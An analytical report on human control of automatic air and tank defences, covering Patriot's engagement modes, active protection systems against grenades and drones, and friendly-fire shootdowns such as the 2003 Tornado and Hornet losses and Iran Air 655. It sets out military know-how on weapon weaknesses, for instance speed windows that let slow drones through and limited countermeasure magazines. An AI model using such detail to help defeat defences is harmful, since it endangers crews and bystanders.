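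The computer places every eligible target that threatens a defended place in a list called the to-be-engaged queue. It recalculates the order once a second, based mainly on how important the threatened place is and how little time remains. In semi-automatic mode, an operator works down the list and presses a button to engage each target, which is called having a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer itself engages the targets while the operators watch and can override it, which is called having a human on the loop.

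John Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, argues in *Patriot Wars* that the difference between the two modes is larger than it sounds. An engineer from the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and in a nuclear war the risk of a mistaken shot would have seemed small. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and damaged aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode.

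Ballistic missiles changed this because they leave so little time to decide. Patriot calculates the time to last launch, which is the time the target needs to reach the defended place minus the time the interceptor needs to get there. An aircraft 80 kilometres from a base and flying at 250 metres per second would arrive in 320 seconds. If the interceptor needs 60 seconds, the crew has 260 seconds to decide. A ballistic missile tracked at 60 kilometres and flying at 1,500 metres per second would arrive in 40 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 seconds, the crew has 25, or about four seconds per missile if six come together.

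One operator could approve a single shot in 25 seconds but could hardly approve six, and the battery may need to fire early enough to leave time for a second attempt. Hawley goes further, arguing that any ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too fast for direct human participation. Leaving the operator out also carries less risk against ballistic missiles, because no airliner descends at 1,500 metres per second. But the risk is lower only if the computer has classified the track correctly. Automatic mode removes the person who might question a false missile track, like the one that led to the loss of an American F-18 in 2003.

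American crews first used automatic mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the army too willing to rely on it.

### What the operators see and can change

The operators see a map of tracks and, when they call it up, the queue. The time left before launch appears beside each target. In automatic mode, the computer fires when that time runs out. The crew can set a delay of up to 30 seconds to keep a target on the screen for review. The full 30 seconds is a useful pause before firing at the aircraft in the example above, but it is longer than the 25 seconds available against the ballistic missile.

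The display could also lag behind the computer. In the version the 1987 manual describes, the computer kept re-sorting its list of targets, but the screen did not show the new order until the operator pressed a button again. A track number blinked when the order on the screen was out of date. An operator in automatic mode might therefore be looking at one target while the computer was about to fire at another.

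Operators could change a track's identity, the zones and the list of defended places. They could also choose between sets of point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war, but they could not change the values themselves. They could switch off the radar, which destroyed any missiles in flight but left the battery blind.

Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement. Most of the controls in the manual apply to whole zones or categories, and crews set them before or between attacks, so once the countdown starts, an operator can mainly let the shot go ahead or stop it. Automatic mode also skips some judgements, such as whether to delay a shot because of terrain. If the computer predicts that a hill will hide the target before the interceptor arrives, it puts an M beside the track. The manual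 advises operators to wait for a better shot when the target is distant and not yet a threat, but in automatic mode the computer doesn't wait.

Scharre argues that Aegis statements express the captain's intentions, while Patriot's automation expresses those of designers who wrote the rules years before. The 1987 manual suggests that he overstates this a little, because Patriot crews did enter the zones, speeds and defended places. But they were entering them into rules that others had written, and the people who write a rule are more likely to know when it will go wrong. Bode and Watts include this kind of understanding, including knowledge of a system's weaknesses, among their three conditions for meaningful human control.

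ARI argues that the conditions for proper oversight are "largely fixed" once a military has fielded a weapon. That fits Patriot better than Aegis, whose crews can rewrite their rules for each voyage, but even Patriot's commanders changed how they used it in the middle of a war. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This resembled the Aegis key, except that the Aegis officer in the demonstration knew that turning the key would fire the missile, while the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready before the F-18 was hit meant only to prepare them.

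The US Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley reported in 2017 that the air force still had to approve every Patriot shot, and that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Approving a class of targets in advance would solve this problem, but then nobody outside the battery would judge the particular track.

### When advice turns into fire

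Software can use the same calculation to advise an operator or to fire a weapon, as Patriot's queue of targets shows. In semi-automatic mode the queue is a list of recommendations, and no missile is launched unless the operator acts. In automatic mode the battery fires at the targets in the queue if the operator does nothing. This distinction holds whether the software uses fixed rules or machine learning, although that choice may greatly affect how easily an operator can tell why a track is in the queue.

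So calling a new AI tool "decision support" does not settle how much control people keep. A program that suggested whether a track was hostile would be advisory if its answer went to a screen and a person then changed the label. If the same program were connected directly to Patriot's identification software in a weapons-tight area, with the battery in automatic mode, it could start an engagement by changing the label from "unknown" to "hostile", without ever issuing an order to fire.

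Networks raise the same issue, and Patriot batteries were already using them in the 1980s. The batteries exchanged tracks and identities through a battalion centre, which could locate a jamming aircraft by combining the directions that several batteries reported. The later U.S. Army manual also describes data links with ships and aircraft. Shared data can correct a mistake, for example when another radar has followed the aircraft since it took off from a friendly airfield, but it can also spread one. In the 1987 system, an identity from higher headquarters normally replaced the one that the battery's computer had worked out. If two units disagreed and the software could not resolve the conflict, it alerted an operator at the battalion centre, who had to decide which was right.

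## How active protection systems defend a tank

Once switched on, a tank's active protection system (APS) detects an incoming grenade or missile, works out whether it will hit, and fires a countermeasure that intercepts it a few metres from the armour. The crew mostly chooses whether to switch the system on, while an Aegis or Patriot crew can choose how much of an engagement to leave to the computer.

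### One engagement

Israel's Trophy, made by Rafael, has four radar antennas around the turret that together cover every direction. According to Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*, when the radar detects a threat, one of two launchers turns towards it and fires a plate of explosively formed projectiles, pieces of metal that an explosion shapes and throws forward at high speed. A mechanical arm then loads another plate.

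Before the launcher fires, the computer checks the object's speed and whether its path meets the vehicle. Suppose the radar finds a grenade 150 metres away and 6 metres to one side of a line through the middle of the tank. A tenth of a second later, the grenade is 120 metres away and 5 metres to the side. It moves inwards 1 metre for every 30 it flies, so it will arrive 1 metre from the middle of the tank. The tank is more than 3 metres wide, so the system should fire. If the grenade had still been 5.8 metres to the side at the second measurement, it would pass 5 metres from the middle and miss.

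The computer needs precise measurements to predict where a projectile will arrive. An error of 30 centimetres in each of the two sideways positions would typically put the prediction off by almost 2 metres. More measurements reduce the error but take time, so a system that has to decide early will sometimes fire at a projectile that would have narrowly missed.

Trophy holds its fire in some cases. On 20 March 2011, near the Gaza border, it detected a missile, calculated that the missile would miss, and did not fire. It also gave the crew the missile's launch location, which they then attacked.

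The countermeasure also has to explode at the right moment. Russia's Arena system sets off its charge about 1.5 metres from the target, and a grenade flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in five milliseconds.

### The speed window

The Soviet system Drozd engaged only objects approaching at between 70 and 700 metres per second, and Arena used the same limits. Drozd's radar measured speed by the Doppler effect, the change in a radio wave's frequency when it bounces off a moving object:

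frequency shift = 2 × speed × radar frequency / speed of light

Drozd's radar worked at 24.5 gigahertz, so its speed window corresponded to Doppler shifts of about 11 to 114 kilohertz. The speeds in this table are typical for objects flying straight at a stationary tank.

| Object | Speed | Frequency shift | Inside the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 15 m/s | 2.5 kHz | No |
| Small attack drone | 25 m/s | 4 kHz | No |
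| Rocket-propelled grenade | 300 m/s | 49 kHz | Yes |
| Rifle bullet near the muzzle | 900 m/s | 147 kHz | No |
| Armour-piercing dart from a tank gun | 1,600 m/s | 261 kHz | No |

The upper speed limit keeps the system from firing at bullets. A tank's armour stops them anyway, and if each bullet triggered a countermeasure, one burst from a machine gun could use up the supply. But the limit can't exclude every bullet, because a typical rifle bullet slows to less than 700 metres per second within a few hundred metres. The system presumably also uses the strength of the echo, since a bullet reflects much less than a grenade.

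The same limit excludes the solid darts that tanks fire at each other. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Как комплекс "Арена-М" поможет защитить танк от дронов* (2026), a review in the Russian government's newspaper, acknowledges that the modernised Arena-M still can't stop them effectively. It uses this weakness to explain why Western armies took little interest in active protection during the Cold War. They expected their tanks to fight other tanks, whereas Israel's tanks mainly faced ambushes with grenades and guided missiles.

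The lower speed limit excludes birds, vehicles and echoes from the ground, which seem to move when the tank does. For decades this limit weakened the tank's protection almost not at all, because every weapon that could destroy a tank from a distance flew much faster than 70 metres per second. Then armies and armed groups began fitting grenade warheads to small drones. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

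An FPV drone flying at 25 metres per second is well below the old minimum speed. Trophy filters out slow objects too, according to *Operation Roaring Lion* (Cranny-Evans, 2026), so a Trophy without the latest upgrade may not detect a drone at all. If the minimum is lowered, the system can detect drones, but it also detects birds, cars and the army's own drones, so designers need another way to distinguish enemy drones from the rest. A Phalanx operator who lowers the gun's minimum target speed has the same problem with airliners.

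### Drozd, Arena, Trophy and Iron Fist

| System | Sensors | Countermeasure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozd (Soviet Union, 1978) | Radar on the turret | 107-millimetre round that bursts into fragments when the target is about 7 metres away | About 60 degrees in front of the turret |
| Arena (Russia, 1990s version) | One radar unit on the turret roof | 26 charges around the turret, which fly up and fire fragments down at the target | About 300 degrees on the T-80 tank |
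| Arena-M (Russia, 2020s) | Several small radars around the turret | 12 fragmenting charges | All round |
| Trophy (Israel, in service from 2011) | Four flat radar antennas | Explosively formed projectiles from two turning launchers | All round |
| Iron Fist (Israel) | Radar, with optional infrared sensors | Small explosive projectile that works by blast | All round |

"All round" describes directions on the compass. It does not mean that a system can stop something coming down from above.

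Arena has many charges ready at once, but each protects only its own sector, so the turret may have to turn if two grenades come from the same side. Trophy can aim its launchers, but each holds only one ready plate and must be reloaded before it can fire again.

Weight and price limit which vehicles can carry these systems. The standard Trophy weighs 820 kilograms, little for a tank of more than 60 tonnes but a lot for a light troop carrier. Rafael sells smaller versions, and the US Army chose Iron Fist for testing on its lighter vehicles mainly because it weighs less.

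### What the crew controls

The crew can shut the system down, as Boulanin and Verbruggen note, but only between shots. A commander who sees it fire at a bird can switch it off before it fires at another, but nobody can approve or stop an individual shot. Among the main families of automatic defensive weapons, active protection systems are the clearest case of a human out of the loop. Phalanx in automatic mode at least gives its operator some seconds to press a stop button.

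Soviet engineers did put a person in the loop where there was time. Shtora, a soft-kill system from the late 1980s, warns the commander when a laser beam hits the tank, which often means that someone is aiming a guided missile. The commander presses a button, the turret turns towards the beam, and launchers put up a smoke screen. A guided missile may take ten seconds or more to arrive from several kilometres away, so the commander can have time to respond. A mistaken smoke screen is also unlikely to kill anyone.

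Makers publish little about safety interlocks, the devices that prevent a weapon from firing in dangerous conditions. An obvious one would block the countermeasure while a crew member's head is outside the hatch. Defence Blog's *Israeli Merkava tank saved by Trophy system from Hezbollah missile* describes a video in which Trophy appears to fire at a missile while a crew member is visible, ducking. This suggests that Trophy has no such interlock, or that crews can bypass it.

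According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, published details suggest that Trophy has an interlock for uncrewed vehicles, which shuts the system down when the vehicle loses contact with its remote operator. This leaves the vehicle unprotected, possibly because an enemy has jammed the link. Without the interlock, however, the vehicle would carry an explosive device that fires by itself and that nobody could switch off. The interlock gives the operator no more control over a single shot than a crew inside the vehicle would have.

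### The danger outside the vehicle

Drozd's fragments weighed 3 grams each, not much less than a standard NATO rifle bullet. The Soviet Union tried the system in Afghanistan, where it reportedly stopped 80 per cent of grenades but caused too much harm to soldiers on foot nearby. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, infantry advancing next to a tank disliked it when a round suddenly went off. The army dropped the system, and the naval infantry put it on about 250 older tanks.

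Later designers tried to make the danger zone smaller. Arena's charges fire downwards, so more fragments should hit the ground close to the tank. Trophy directs its projectiles into a narrow area in front of the target, and Iron Fist relies on blast, with a casing that burns up instead of breaking into fragments. None of these designs removes the danger from the incoming warhead, which may explode in the air when the countermeasure hits it. The warhead would have exploded against the tank anyway, so active protection changes where that explosion happens and adds the danger from the countermeasure itself.

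The Russian review says that friendly infantry must still stay away from a tank while Arena-M is working. That rule conflicts with how Russia has used these tanks. *Russia’s tank shield shot down seven drones—Ukraine destroyed the tank anyway* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in the assaults of summer 2026, a tank's main job was to survive long enough to drop infantry near the Ukrainian lines. Soldiers climbing off a tank are inside the danger zone, and drones are most likely to attack at that moment. The commander then has to choose between exposing them to the drones and to the tank's own fragments.

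Civilians are less able to keep clear, because they don't know that the tank has such a system or when it is on. Boulanin and Verbruggen list the threat to civilians and friendly troops among the reasons the United States, a pioneer of active protection, had not fielded it by 2017. The US military also worried about the very short reaction times and enemy countermeasures.

The army changed its mind quickly, testing Trophy on Abrams tanks in 2017 and signing a $193 million contract the next year. By January 2021 it had received about 400 systems, enough for the tanks of four brigades. Boulanin and Verbruggen had linked the new urgency to the spread of anti-tank weapons and to concern about Russia. The purchase is therefore weak evidence that the danger to bystanders had gone away, since the army may have decided that losing tanks and crews was worse.

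Iron Fist took longer to reach American vehicles. The army chose it for the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle in 2018, but the Bradley couldn't supply enough electricity and some interceptions failed. A later version stopped about 70 per cent of threats. If failures are independent, it would stop both of two grenades about half the time.

European armies are also adopting Trophy. Real Clear Defense's *Europe Looks to Israeli Tech to Defend Tanks* (2026) reports a contract of about $380 million, signed in January 2026, to put the system on new Leopard tanks for Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia.

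### Trials, Gaza and Lebanon

Israel's defence ministry said that Trophy stopped more than 90 per cent of attacks in trials on German Leopard tanks in 2021, and a lighter version reportedly exceeded 95 per cent in trials in 2018. Neither figure is much use without the number of shots fired. If the 95 per cent came from 19 successes in 20 firings, the true rate could easily be as low as 80 per cent.

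Trophy made its first interception in combat near Gaza on 1 March 2011. Its reputation comes mainly from the 2014 Gaza war, in which Israel reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. Boulanin and Verbruggen credit this to Trophy, but Israel would probably have lost fewer vehicles in Gaza even without it, because Hezbollah had many guided missiles in 2006 and had spent years preparing its positions.

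The number of interceptions in 2014 is also uncertain. One Israeli account reports more than a dozen, with no tanks damaged, while others report dozens, with no false alarms. If Trophy faced 15 attacks, for example, it would have about a one-in-five chance of stopping them all even if it normally failed one time in ten. The war is evidence that Trophy works against grenades and guided missiles, but not enough to show whether it is very good or nearly perfect.

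Reports that Trophy caused no civilian casualties in 2014 are harder to rely on. The war killed more than 2,000 people in Gaza, many of them in streets where tanks, artillery and aircraft were all firing. Investigators would rarely be able to trace a fragment wound to a tank's countermeasure, so harm from Trophy could have gone unnoticed.

Official claims since then contain little that outsiders can check. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Historic ceremony in Germany marks the launch of the first Leopard tank* credits Trophy with "multiple successful intercepts" but gives no number. Rafael has cited 500,000 hours of operation, which shows how long the systems were switched on. Judging performance would require knowing how many weapons would have hit and how many of those Trophy stopped.

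Israel and Rafael have reason to publish interceptions, while Hezbollah has reason to publish hits, so its videos from Lebanon have the opposite bias. The video of the crew member ducking came from Hezbollah, which claimed a successful strike with an Almas, an Iranian copy of Israel's Spike missile. The footage, from the missile's own camera, ends before showing whether it hit.

Hezbollah began using FPV drones on a large scale in 2026. Cranny-Evans cites a count by Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who had recorded 25 attacks by 21 April, 22 of them on vehicles. The videos usually stop at impact, so the count is of attempted attacks, not confirmed damage. On 1 May, Hezbollah published footage from a second drone showing a Merkava's ammunition exploding after a hit. The Washington Examiner's *Hezbollah scores first confirmed Merkava tank kill with an FPV drone*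 (2026) reports that the tank was standing still and that the drone struck the protective cage on its roof. It is unknown whether the tank's Trophy system was switched on or had the upgrade against drones.

Russian analyst Yuri Lyamin says that Trophy stopped guided missiles in Lebanon but did not react to FPV drones. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Комплекс активной защиты "Арена-М" показывает себя лучше зарубежных аналогов* (2026) quotes him in an article that praises the Russian system, so he is hardly neutral. But his description fits a radar that filters out slow objects.

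Fabian (2026), in *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones*, calls these drones' grenade warheads only marginally effective against Israeli armour, so most hits probably do limited damage to a tank. The first fatal FPV attack on Israeli forces, on 26 April, hit soldiers who were repairing their tank. Active protection is poorly suited to that situation because a countermeasure fired from the tank could wound the people working on it.

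### Adapting to drones and attacks from above

Attacks from above worry tank crews because the roof has the thinnest armour. In October 2023 Hamas damaged several Israeli tanks with grenades dropped from civilian drones. Guided missiles such as the Almas can also strike the roof by climbing and then diving onto the target. Rafael did not originally design Trophy for threats at such steep angles.

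In January 2025 a Rafael representative said that Trophy could now intercept drones, after tests in 2024, as Calibre Defence's *IAV 2025* (2025) reported. The upgrade needs new software and minor hardware changes, according to Army Recognition's *Israel's Rafael upgrades its Trophy active protection system to counter kamikaze drones* (2025), so armies can upgrade the systems they already have. Company sources told Lappin that the upgrade also covers diving missiles but declined to explain how it works. A defence source quoted by Security Magazin was more cautious about the upgrades to Trophy and Iron Fist, saying that "the initial capability has been proven but work continues".

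The fighting in Lebanon suggests that either the caution was justified or few tanks had the upgrade. Cranny-Evans could not establish in April 2026 how widely the army had installed it. By August Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures of all kinds. Crissy (2026) reported in *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* that Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 drone attacks since March. Crews have added nets and roof cages, according to The War Zone's *Israel Now Using Netting To Protect Combat Vehicles* (2026).

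Jamming, the usual soft-kill defence against drones, fails against most of the drones Hezbollah has used recently. These trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, according to *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. They have no radio link to jam, so defenders have to destroy or physically block them.

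Russia's Arena-M provides the best public evidence that active protection can stop drones. Its prospects looked poor in late 2025, when the Russian analyst Viktor Murakhovsky described "fundamental" faults in its radar and software, according to Litnarovych's *After 30 Years in Development, Russia's Cutting-Edge Arena-M APS Still Can't Stop*. In late July 2026, Russia sent several tanks with Arena-M into an assault near Dobropillia in eastern Ukraine. Early videos showed drones hitting one of the tanks, and some observers concluded that the system had failed.

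Closer study changed that view. In *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV*, Vranic and Barton (2026) examined footage of tank number 133 for the defence publisher Janes. The blast in the video goes upwards, which suggests a launching charge rather than a drone hitting the tank, and burning debris lies behind the tank as it drives on. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone specialist who spoke to the unit that attacked the tank, reported seven interceptions before the charges ran out. "Unfortunately, it works," he wrote. His number deserves some trust because he had no reason to flatter a Russian weapon, but the video supports only one interception.

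Other drones then destroyed the tank. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 9, 2026* (2026) cited a Russian military blogger who said Arena-M holds only 12 charges. If the tank started with all 12 and used them all, its seven interceptions work out to about six for every ten charges. Putiata said it took 15 to 20 drones to destroy each vehicle. But ISW wrote that Arena-M had increased the number needed by 15 to 20, which is hard to reconcile with seven interceptions and looks like a misreading of the same claim.

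Even 20 drones, at an assumed $500 each, would cost $10,000, far less than a tank. One estimate puts the export version of the older Arena at $300,000. By late August Russia was reportedly working on a larger magazine, perhaps with 36 charges. At the same rate, these would stop 21 drones, so the attackers would need about 30 in all instead of 15 to 20. ISW judged that Arena-M by itself only raises the cost and effort of stopping an assault.

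Arena-M's performance against diving missiles is less certain. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's review repeats the developers' claim that the system can defeat the American Javelin and the Israeli Spike, both of which can attack from above, but then says that its potential against such attacks needs more research.

Drones also weaken the usual reason for leaving the crew out of the decision to fire, which is that a grenade arrives too quickly for a person to react. A drone that the radar picks up 300 metres away, flying at 25 metres per second, takes 12 seconds to arrive. In that time a commander could see an alert and cancel the shot if the drone was friendly or if soldiers were standing beside the tank. The system could still time the shot itself. This would need a radar that reliably finds small drones at that distance, and the commander would be overwhelmed if ten arrived together.

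Designers seem to be giving the computer more to do. Egozi reports in *AI Supercharges Rafael’s TROPHY Active Protection System* that Rafael has added AI to help Trophy detect and classify threats, particularly those from above. Ukrainian developers are also using AI, and in September 2026 General Oleksandr Syrskyi said that systems under test had stopped 60 to 80 per cent of FPV drones.

Better classification could reduce false alarms, which matters more once the system has to consider slow objects. But with a fixed speed limit, an engineer can guarantee that the system will never fire at anything slower than 70 metres per second. If the system relies on software trained on examples, testers can only estimate how often it will mistake a bird or a friendly drone for a threat, and the crew cannot correct the mistake before the countermeasure fires. Placing fixed limits on the trained software,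 such as a minimum speed or a sector in which the system may not fire, would restore some of that guarantee.

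## Accidents and friendly fire

Automatic defensive weapons have hit friendly ships and friendly and civilian aircraft under almost every degree of human control. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode hit an American battleship in 1991, and ships' captains ordered the shots that destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. Official investigations are the best evidence of what went wrong, but governments have released some of them only as summaries or with long passages blacked out.

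### The *Jarrett* and the *Missouri*

On 25 February 1991, during the first Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a group of warships. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated strips that produces a false radar echo. According to NavWeaps, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode, malfunctioned, and fired a burst at the cloud. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, about 5 kilometres away, but injured nobody. The British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down the Silkworm with a missile.

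The word "malfunctioned" doesn't explain why the gun would have fired at chaff. Chaff drifts with the wind, far more slowly than any missile, so the gun's minimum target speed should have ruled it out. The distance is also hard to explain, because Phalanx normally opens fire at about 3.7 kilometres and its bullets fly 5.5 kilometres at most. Either the chaff or the *Missouri* was closer to the *Jarrett* than this account suggests, or the gun had a more serious fault than picking the wrong target. Someone may also have fired it manually, although no public evidence supports that.

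If the gun did fire by itself, a supervisor had almost no chance to stop it, because the older gun took about two seconds to fire a burst of 100 rounds. An operator who had to approve the shot might have noticed the battleship behind the target.

A similar accident in October 1989 killed an officer on USS *Iwo Jima*. A Phalanx on another ship hit a drone, then fired at it again as it fell, and bullets struck *Iwo Jima*. That gun seems to have worked as designed, since the falling drone still moved like a target.

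### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when an American Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres), killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The best public account of the accident is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the screen showed the symbol for a radar-homing anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. A human was in the loop, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire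 in self-defence.

The computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the classification criteria were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

An encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the misclassification. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF equipment before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed procedures for flying home without IFF, but only if they had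 known it had failed.

The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. Loading the code may have made no difference, because a power failure could have disabled both codes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its normal links, not that it fired by itself. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The planners who wrote the return procedures had also not taken the Patriots' positions into account.

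Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. FlightGlobal reports that the battery destroyed it from 25 kilometres away. A jet descending at 230 metres per second takes almost two minutes to fly that far, but an anti-radiation missile averaging 900 metres per second takes 28 seconds, so a crew that believed the computer's classification would have risked their lives by waiting. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms.

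The two governments explained the accident differently. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British summary lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern the Patriot system, its crew or its rules. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British version is more convincing because a silent transponder could not have made the Tornado look like a missile if the criteria for identifying missiles had been narrower.

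The accounts also differ on the crew's experience. FlightGlobal calls them "newly trained", while the British summary says they were fully trained. Both may be right, since a soldier can complete a course without having seen a real attack.

### An order to get ready

On 2 April 2003, ten days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18C Hornet back to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. American commanders had kept Patriot launchers on standby since the Tornado shootdown as a precaution.

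The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook a U.S. Navy Hornet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official summary did not explain the mistake.

Hawley, the army psychologist who later assessed both shootdowns, supplies much of the missing detail. Electromagnetic interference had created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker switched on near the predicted meeting point, where it found White's aircraft instead of a missile.

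Two batteries reported the same missile. If interference produced both tracks, the second report added very little evidence that the missile was real, though it must have looked like confirmation. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Accounts differ on what the order meant. The official summary, as quoted by NBC News, says that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and therefore ordered the battery to launch status, which sounds like a decision to fire. Hawley says that the director wanted only to prepare and did not realise that the order would release a missile, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Hawley had long opposed the use of automatic mode, so he had a position to defend, but he had also discussed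 the findings with the officer who led the army's inquiry.

The army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because there had been enough evidence to destroy the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. He doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft, since they had fired at what the computer had classified as a ballistic missile.

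A separate approval step would probably not have saved White, because the operator would have seen an apparent missile, with a second battery reporting the same thing, and had perhaps 20 seconds to decide. The step would have helped only if the operator had other information, such as a report from a radar that detected no missile.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

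Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shots amount to one per 20,500 flights. That error rate is low, but real missiles were so rare that friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 targets, or 18 per cent. With the same traffic and nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights to reduce the friendly share to 1 per cent.

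The task force similarly argued that, with about 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen eventually. It added that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

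According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to stop ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The task force recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions. The Hornet case supports this, but the Tornado case shows that it would not be enough, because the operators in that case already had to decide whether to fire. They needed narrower criteria, a better view of the airspace and practice in doubting the computer.

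### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit the port side forward of the bridge. One exploded and the other spread burning fuel through the ship. Thirty-seven sailors died and 21 were wounded.

The *Stark* didn't fire a shot. Its Phalanx was on standby, its chaff launchers were not armed, and the radar that guided its longer-range missiles could not detect the aircraft past the ship's own structure. NavWeaps rightly concludes that Phalanx failed because it was not turned on, but turning it on might not have been enough. The gun on this class of frigate stands on the hangar roof near the stern, so the superstructure may have blocked its line of fire to missiles coming in towards the bow until the ship turned.

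In this case the people in charge had withheld permission to fire, and the machine made no error. Their caution was understandable, since Iraq was not at war with the United States and an automatic gun without IFF is dangerous in busy airspace. But it meant the crew had to recognise an attack before the ship could defend itself.

Less than 14 months later, another American crew in the same region made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers authorised two missiles, which destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

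Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code, but several people in the combat information centre had reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. One operator also reported a military code. He had probably left his IFF equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had flown on, and picked up the code from another aircraft on the ground. Fogarty concluded that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

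The equipment made this mistake more likely. The large screens did not show the aircraft's altitude, so someone had to read successive numbers from a small display to tell whether it was climbing, which was hard to do in the middle of a gun battle. The network had also replaced the airliner's first track number with one from another ship and then reused the old number for a different aircraft. Some later analysts suspect that Rogers asked about the old number and was given accurate information about the other aircraft.

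A human was in the loop throughout, but human approval did not protect the airliner. Strict automatic fire might have spared it, because a rule limited to fast, low objects that sent no IFF reply would not have matched an aircraft climbing past 3,000 metres and transmitting a civilian code. The same kind of rule would endanger other aircraft, such as a low-flying fighter with a broken transponder.

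Bode and Watts study Flight 655 alongside two later airliner shootdowns. Missile crews chose to fire on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and on a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020, killing 176. The worst losses of life in these cases have come from weapons that people deliberately fired at aircraft they had misidentified.

### The wrong end of the tow cable

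On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* accidentally shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a radar-reflecting target for the ship's gunnery exercise. The ship's Phalanx was under manual control. The ship's radar locked on to the aircraft instead of the target, and the gunnery officer ordered the shot too early, while the gun could still reach the A-6. Both crew members ejected and survived.

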